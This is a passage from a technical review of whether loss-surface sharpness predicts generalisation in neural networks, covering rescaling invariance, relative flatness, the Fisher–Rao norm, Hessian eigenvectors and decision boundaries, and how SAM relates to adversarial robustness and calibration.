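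Cross-entropy, which most classifiers use instead of squared error, weakens the link further. For a two-class ReLU network without normalisation layers, the trace is the average of p(1 − p) times the squared length of F's gradient with respect to the weights. When the network is confident, p(1 − p) is nearly zero, so the training loss can be flat even if F is steep in both the weights and the inputs.

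### Rescaling the layers

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) raised a more basic objection, which is that the same function can have almost any weight sharpness. Multiplying the weights into a ReLU layer by a positive number *a* and dividing the weights out of it by *a* changes the sharpness but leaves the function unchanged. The same rescaling can inflate the product of spectral norms.

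For example, let F(x) = v·ReLU(ux) − 1, with trainable weights u and v. The training inputs are x = 2, with target 1, and x = −1, with target −1. The network fits both exactly whenever u is positive and uv = 1, and its boundary is then at x = 1. With squared error, the largest eigenvalue of the weight Hessian is 2(u² + v²).

| u | v | Boundary | Slope of F at x = 2 | Largest eigenvalue | u² times the second derivative in u |
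|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x = 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | x = 1 | 1 | 200.02 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | x = 1 | 1 | 200.02 | 2 |

Dinh and colleagues prove that such rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large at any minimum where the Hessian isn't zero. They also show that another popular measure of flatness, the volume of the connected region of weights with nearly the same loss, is infinite at every minimum of a two-layer ReLU network. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) proves that shrinking one layer's matrix can also make the sharpness arbitrarily high in networks with no activation functions.

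Rescaling can't make the example arbitrarily flat, though, because the largest eigenvalue is at least 4 when uv = 1. Low sharpness therefore restricts which function the network can compute, while high sharpness may reflect only an uneven division of weight between the layers. Training doesn't divide the weight at random, so sharpness may still be informative when comparing networks trained in the same way.

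### Measures that resist rescaling

The last column of the table suggests a remedy, which is to multiply the curvature by the squared size of the weights. Relative flatness, from *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020), does this for a single layer, usually the last. Despite the name, higher values mean a sharper minimum. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, derive a simple formula for a commonly used upper bound on it. For one image, the bound is

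‖V‖² ‖φ‖² Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ),

where V is the last layer's weight matrix, φ is the list of features entering that layer, and pⱼ is the probability of class j. The sum is close to zero whenever the network is confident.

The Fisher–Rao norm multiplies each weight by the loss's derivative with respect to that weight. Rescaling a weight by a factor *a* divides its derivative by *a*, so the product stays the same. In a ReLU network without biases, the products for a score add up to that score times the number of layers, so the norm depends only on the number of layers and the scores for the training images. With two classes, an image's contribution is proportional to (1 − p)F, where F is the correct class's score minus the other's and p is the probability given to the correct class. This is 0.27 at F = 1 and 0.033 at F = 5, so this measure also falls as a network becomes more confident.

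Adaptive sharpness lets each weight change in proportion to its size. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested several versions of it on networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on large image and language models after fine-tuning. These measures did not correlate well with generalisation, but they did correlate with training settings such as the learning rate, which could help or harm accuracy depending on the task. In several cases, sharper minima had lower error on data from a different source than the training data.

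A measure that is unaffected by layer rescaling can still depend on the weights as well as the function they compute. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) points out that rescaling is only one of many ways to change the weights of a large network without changing its function. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025), which proposes another measure unaffected by rescaling, notes that such measures can differ in how well they track generalisation.

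*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that an upper bound on relative flatness can change when the classifier's outputs don't. Adding the same vector to every row of V shifts all the logits equally, so the probabilities and the exact relative flatness stay the same. The bound contains ‖V‖², however, so it grows without limit as the added vector gets larger. The common convention of setting one class's row to zero doubles the bound on average, compared with centring the rows around zero. Subtracting the mean row before computing the bound removes the effect of the added vector.

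### What the weight Hessian reveals about the boundary

*Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary* (Sabanayagam, Behrens and colleagues, 2023) examines the eigenvectors of the weight Hessian instead of reducing the Hessian to one number. Most of the Hessian's eigenvalues are close to zero, but a few outliers are much larger. Earlier studies found roughly as many outliers as classes.

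For each input, they computed the loss using the network's predicted class as the label, then took the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights. They measured the cosine between this gradient and each leading eigenvector of the Hessian. In a one-dimensional example with five training points, the network's boundary consisted of two points and the Hessian had two outlier eigenvalues. Gradients for inputs near one boundary point aligned with the first eigenvector, and gradients for inputs near the other aligned with the second. On two-dimensional datasets, different leading eigenvectors could also match different sections of the boundary.

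Sabanayagam and colleagues emphasise that the cosine also changed sign across the boundary. With two classes, this always happens, because the predicted class switches there and reverses the gradient. The high alignment is better evidence, and it makes sense because the factor p(1 − p) gives training points near the boundary the most weight in the Hessian.

To obtain more complicated boundaries than normal training produces, the researchers fitted some networks to random labels before training them on the correct ones, and trained others from unusually large initial weights. Both methods worked, and more eigenvectors were aligned with the training gradients than after normal training. The table gives averages over five runs on a two-dimensional dataset with three classes.

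| Starting point | Share of eigenvectors aligned with training gradients | Trace | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.055 | 0.176 | 0.114 |
| Fitted to random labels | 0.156 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Large weights | 0.114 | 0.021 | 0.017 |

The network with the most complicated boundary looks almost 60 times flatter than the one with the simplest when flatness is measured by trace or largest eigenvalue. Sabanayagam and colleagues note that the networks with the smallest traces had trained for the most epochs. Longer training could explain the difference, because it would make the networks more confident and shrink p(1 − p).

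Counting aligned eigenvectors avoids this problem, but the count indicates how many sections a boundary has, not how sharply each one bends. It can also miss complexity far from the training points. For two networks trained on a checkerboard pattern, it failed to distinguish a nearly straight boundary close to the data from a more winding boundary with a wider margin. The experiments used very small problems, the largest being subsets of a few handwritten digits.

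### Sharper networks that do better

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, propose that sharpness reflects the complexity of the learned function, and that the task may require that complexity. They began with 100 points on two concentric circles, one circle per class. Moving the inner circle outward narrows the gap the boundary has to pass through. They trained a small fully connected network from 100 random initializations at each of ten gap sizes.

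Every network classified all the training and test points correctly, yet both the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness rose as the gap narrowed. Sharpness therefore doesn't require memorisation. Randomising some labels instead made the networks much sharper and mostly less accurate, so memorisation can produce sharpness too.

They then trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different forms of regularisation. Each method used the same ten sets of initial weights and the same order of training images, which makes the comparison unusually well controlled. They measured corruption accuracy, which is accuracy on images degraded by changes such as noise, compression and altered contrast. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy among images with similar confidence. If a network is 90% confident on a group of images and gets 80%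 of them right, the gap for that group is 0.10.

| Training | Test accuracy | Calibration error | Corruption accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness (higher is sharper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 0.186 | 58.6% | 0.032 | 34.6 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 0.174 | 58.6% | 0.065 | 59.8 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 0.108 | 66.3% | 0.107 | 75.1 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 0.096 | 67.1% | 0.127 | 88.8 |
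| Augmentation | 88.6% | 0.077 | 68.8% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 0.014 | 71.4% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

Augmentation means randomly rotating and cropping the training images. The unregularised baseline had the flattest minimum and was worst or nearly worst on every measure of performance. The best networks, trained with augmentation and SAM, were also the most consistent. Two of these networks trained from different starting points disagreed on 6.9% of test images, compared with 28.2% for the baseline. Weight decay alone produced a statistically significant improvement only in calibration.

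The results for CIFAR-100 were similar. Combining augmentation with SAM raised accuracy from 53.0% to 70.5% and relative flatness from 32 to 4,197. There were exceptions on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, where SAM alone raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% but lowered the Fisher–Rao norm from 0.479 to 0.427. Mason-Williams and colleagues report the same overall pattern for another convolutional network and a vision transformer.

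These experiments are strong evidence that a better network can have a sharper minimum by these measures. They are weaker evidence that the better networks had more complex boundaries, because lower confidence could explain much of the increase in measured sharpness. The baseline classified 100% of its training images correctly, but the network with augmentation and SAM classified only 97.7% (test accuracy plus generalisation gap). A network that hasn't fully fitted its training images is less confident on some of them, which raises both measures.

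The same pattern appears when SAM's radius varies.

| SAM radius ρ | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Calibration error | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 100% | 72.0% | 0.186 | 34.6 |
| 0.0025 | 100% | 73.3% | 0.176 | 22.3 |
| 0.05 | 100% | 79.4% | 0.108 | 75.1 |
| 0.25 | 93% | 83.5% | 0.026 | 4,876 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 62.9% | 0.079 | 4,156 |

Relative flatness rose 65-fold between radii of 0.05 and 0.25, as the network stopped fitting every training image. The network trained at the smallest radius was flatter and slightly better than the baseline, so improvement doesn't require sharpness either.

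A test with random labels also provides evidence against treating relative flatness as a measure of complexity. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained networks to fit completely random CIFAR-10 labels, which should require a very complicated boundary. Relative flatness rose only from 33.7 to 47.1, whereas augmentation had raised it 84-fold. The Fisher–Rao norm rose sharply, from 0.031 to 283. But the researchers measured it on correctly labelled images, most of which these networks would misclassify, and confident errors make the norm large regardless of the boundary's shape.

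The finding that SAM increases sharpness need not contradict SAM's objective, which is to lower the worst loss within a distance ρ. Neither the Fisher–Rao norm nor relative flatness measures that loss. A third measure in the study averages the change in loss over 100 perturbations, but at a scale of only ρ/200. Mason-Williams and colleagues likewise conclude that SAM gives robustness in important nearby directions without making the minimum flat by every measure. They leave open how training method, learned function and sharpness affect one another.

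### SAM and adversarial robustness

Changing an image x by δ has the same effect on the next layer as adding Wδxᵀ/‖x‖² to the first-layer weights W, which suggests that SAM could protect against adversarial inputs. This weight change has size at most ‖W‖‖δ‖/‖x‖. If a network's loss on x stays low for every change to W up to that size, it also stays low for the altered image.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) tested this with AutoAttack in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images, then on attacked images with an l2 limit of 32/255 (about 0.125), a quarter of the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

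| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% / 31.7% | 76.5% / 11.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.4% / 43.6% | 77.7% / 19.6% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% / 51.8% | 78.7% / 25.4% |
| Adversarial, l2 limit of 0.5 | 89.2% / 84.8% | 64.2% / 57.5% |

SAM improved adversarial robustness without reducing ordinary accuracy, but the resulting robustness was still far below that of adversarial training. One reason may be that SAM computes a single weight change for a whole batch, while an attacker computes a separate perturbation for each image. The weight change that imitates an attack on one image may have little effect on the loss for the others, so SAM may do little to protect against it.

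Zhang and colleagues also compare the methods in a linear classifier with one reliable feature and many weak ones that an attacker can easily reverse. Each weak feature averages η times the label. Adversarial training with limit ε multiplies the relative weight on the reliable feature by η/(η − ε), and SAM with radius ε multiplies it by about 1 + ⅔ε². For η = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the factors are 2 and 1.007. SAM needs a much larger ε for the same effect, although its ε limits changes to the weights rather than the inputs.

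The evidence conflicts on whether SAM improves accuracy on corrupted images. Zhang and colleagues found that SAM with ρ = 0.3 lowered average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 34.9% to 32.6%, whereas Mason-Williams and colleagues found a clear gain. Mason-Williams's baseline was much weaker, with 72% accuracy on unaltered images compared with 94.5% for Zhang's, so any regularisation had more room to improve it.

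SAM can also be combined with adversarial training. Adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs both images and weights, raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.8% to 86.3% in the same l2 test.

More recently, Walter and colleagues argue that flatness guarantees robustness only locally. In their experiments, gradient attacks often carried an image through a sharp region and into a large flat one, which they call the "Uncanny Valley", where the network was confidently wrong. This can happen because the term p(1 − p) in the formula for relative flatness is the same at F = −5 as at F = 5, so we can't tell a confident error from a confident correct answer from the flatness at a point alone.

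Opazo found a flaw in the local guarantee too. Its proof assumes that the average training loss is at a minimum, then drops the gradient term for each example, but individual gradients can be nonzero even when their average is zero. Opazo's counterexample has three training examples with the same input, x = 1, two labelled 1 and one labelled 0. The best classifier gives label 1 a probability of two thirds. Moving the input to 0.99 raises the loss for label 1 by 0.0023, more than 210 times the maximum given by the published formula.

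The missing gradient term also matters in real networks. Opazo perturbed the last-layer features of five CIFAR-10 ResNets by 0.1% of their length, using 2,048 test images, and found that this term was typically about ten times as large as the curvature term in the formula. Opazo's corrected bound includes the gradient term, but it bounds changes to the features, so a guarantee for images also requires a Lipschitz constant for all the earlier layers. Upper bounds on that constant are often very loose.

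### Sharpness and calibration

Weight sharpness and calibration error both depend on a network's confidence. If the network classifies every training image correctly, its calibration error on those images is the average gap between its confidence and 100%. With two classes and confidence p, the gap for each image is 1 − p, and the corresponding factor in the weight Hessian is p(1 − p). Both are at most e^(−F), so both shrink as the score F grows.

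In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for any number of classes, provided the scores don't change too fast with the weights. They also tracked both quantities while training a small fully connected network on CIFAR-10. They measured sharpness as the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss–Newton matrix, the part of the weight Hessian that comes from first derivatives of the scores. The table gives the correlation between sharpness and calibration error during training, averaged over four learning rates.

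| Optimiser | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| SAM | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| AdamW | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Muon | 0.63 | −0.10 |

Muon, like AdamW, is an optimiser that rescales the gradient before each update. With Muon, calibration error fell almost to zero on the training images but stayed high on the test images, because the network became very confident even when it was wrong. SAM kept sharpness lower than ordinary gradient descent did, but its calibration error on the training images peaked at a similar level. Lower sharpness alone therefore didn't improve calibration during training.

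This is consistent with the better calibration of the sharper networks in the ResNet-18 experiments. Those experiments compared different training methods at the end of training, while Morosini and colleagues followed each network over time. The unregularised ResNet-18 had fitted all its training images, so it was flat on them. It was badly calibrated on test images because it was just as confident about many that it misclassified.

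Morosini and colleagues then added two penalties to the cross-entropy. The first is on differences between the network's predictions for an image and for an attacked version of it, and the second is on the squared input gradient of the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit. For a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 with Muon, using both penalties cut test calibration error from 0.065 to 0.019. The network trained with SAM was already well calibrated, and its error fell only from 0.020 to 0.017.

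With stochastic gradient descent, the input-gradient penalty alone cut calibration error from 0.081 to 0.053 and raised test accuracy from 75.2% to 80.8%. Srinivas and colleagues found almost no change in accuracy from a gradient penalty, but their networks were already well trained. Morosini and colleagues stopped every run after 10,000 steps and attribute the accuracy gains partly to regularisation helping in such short training.
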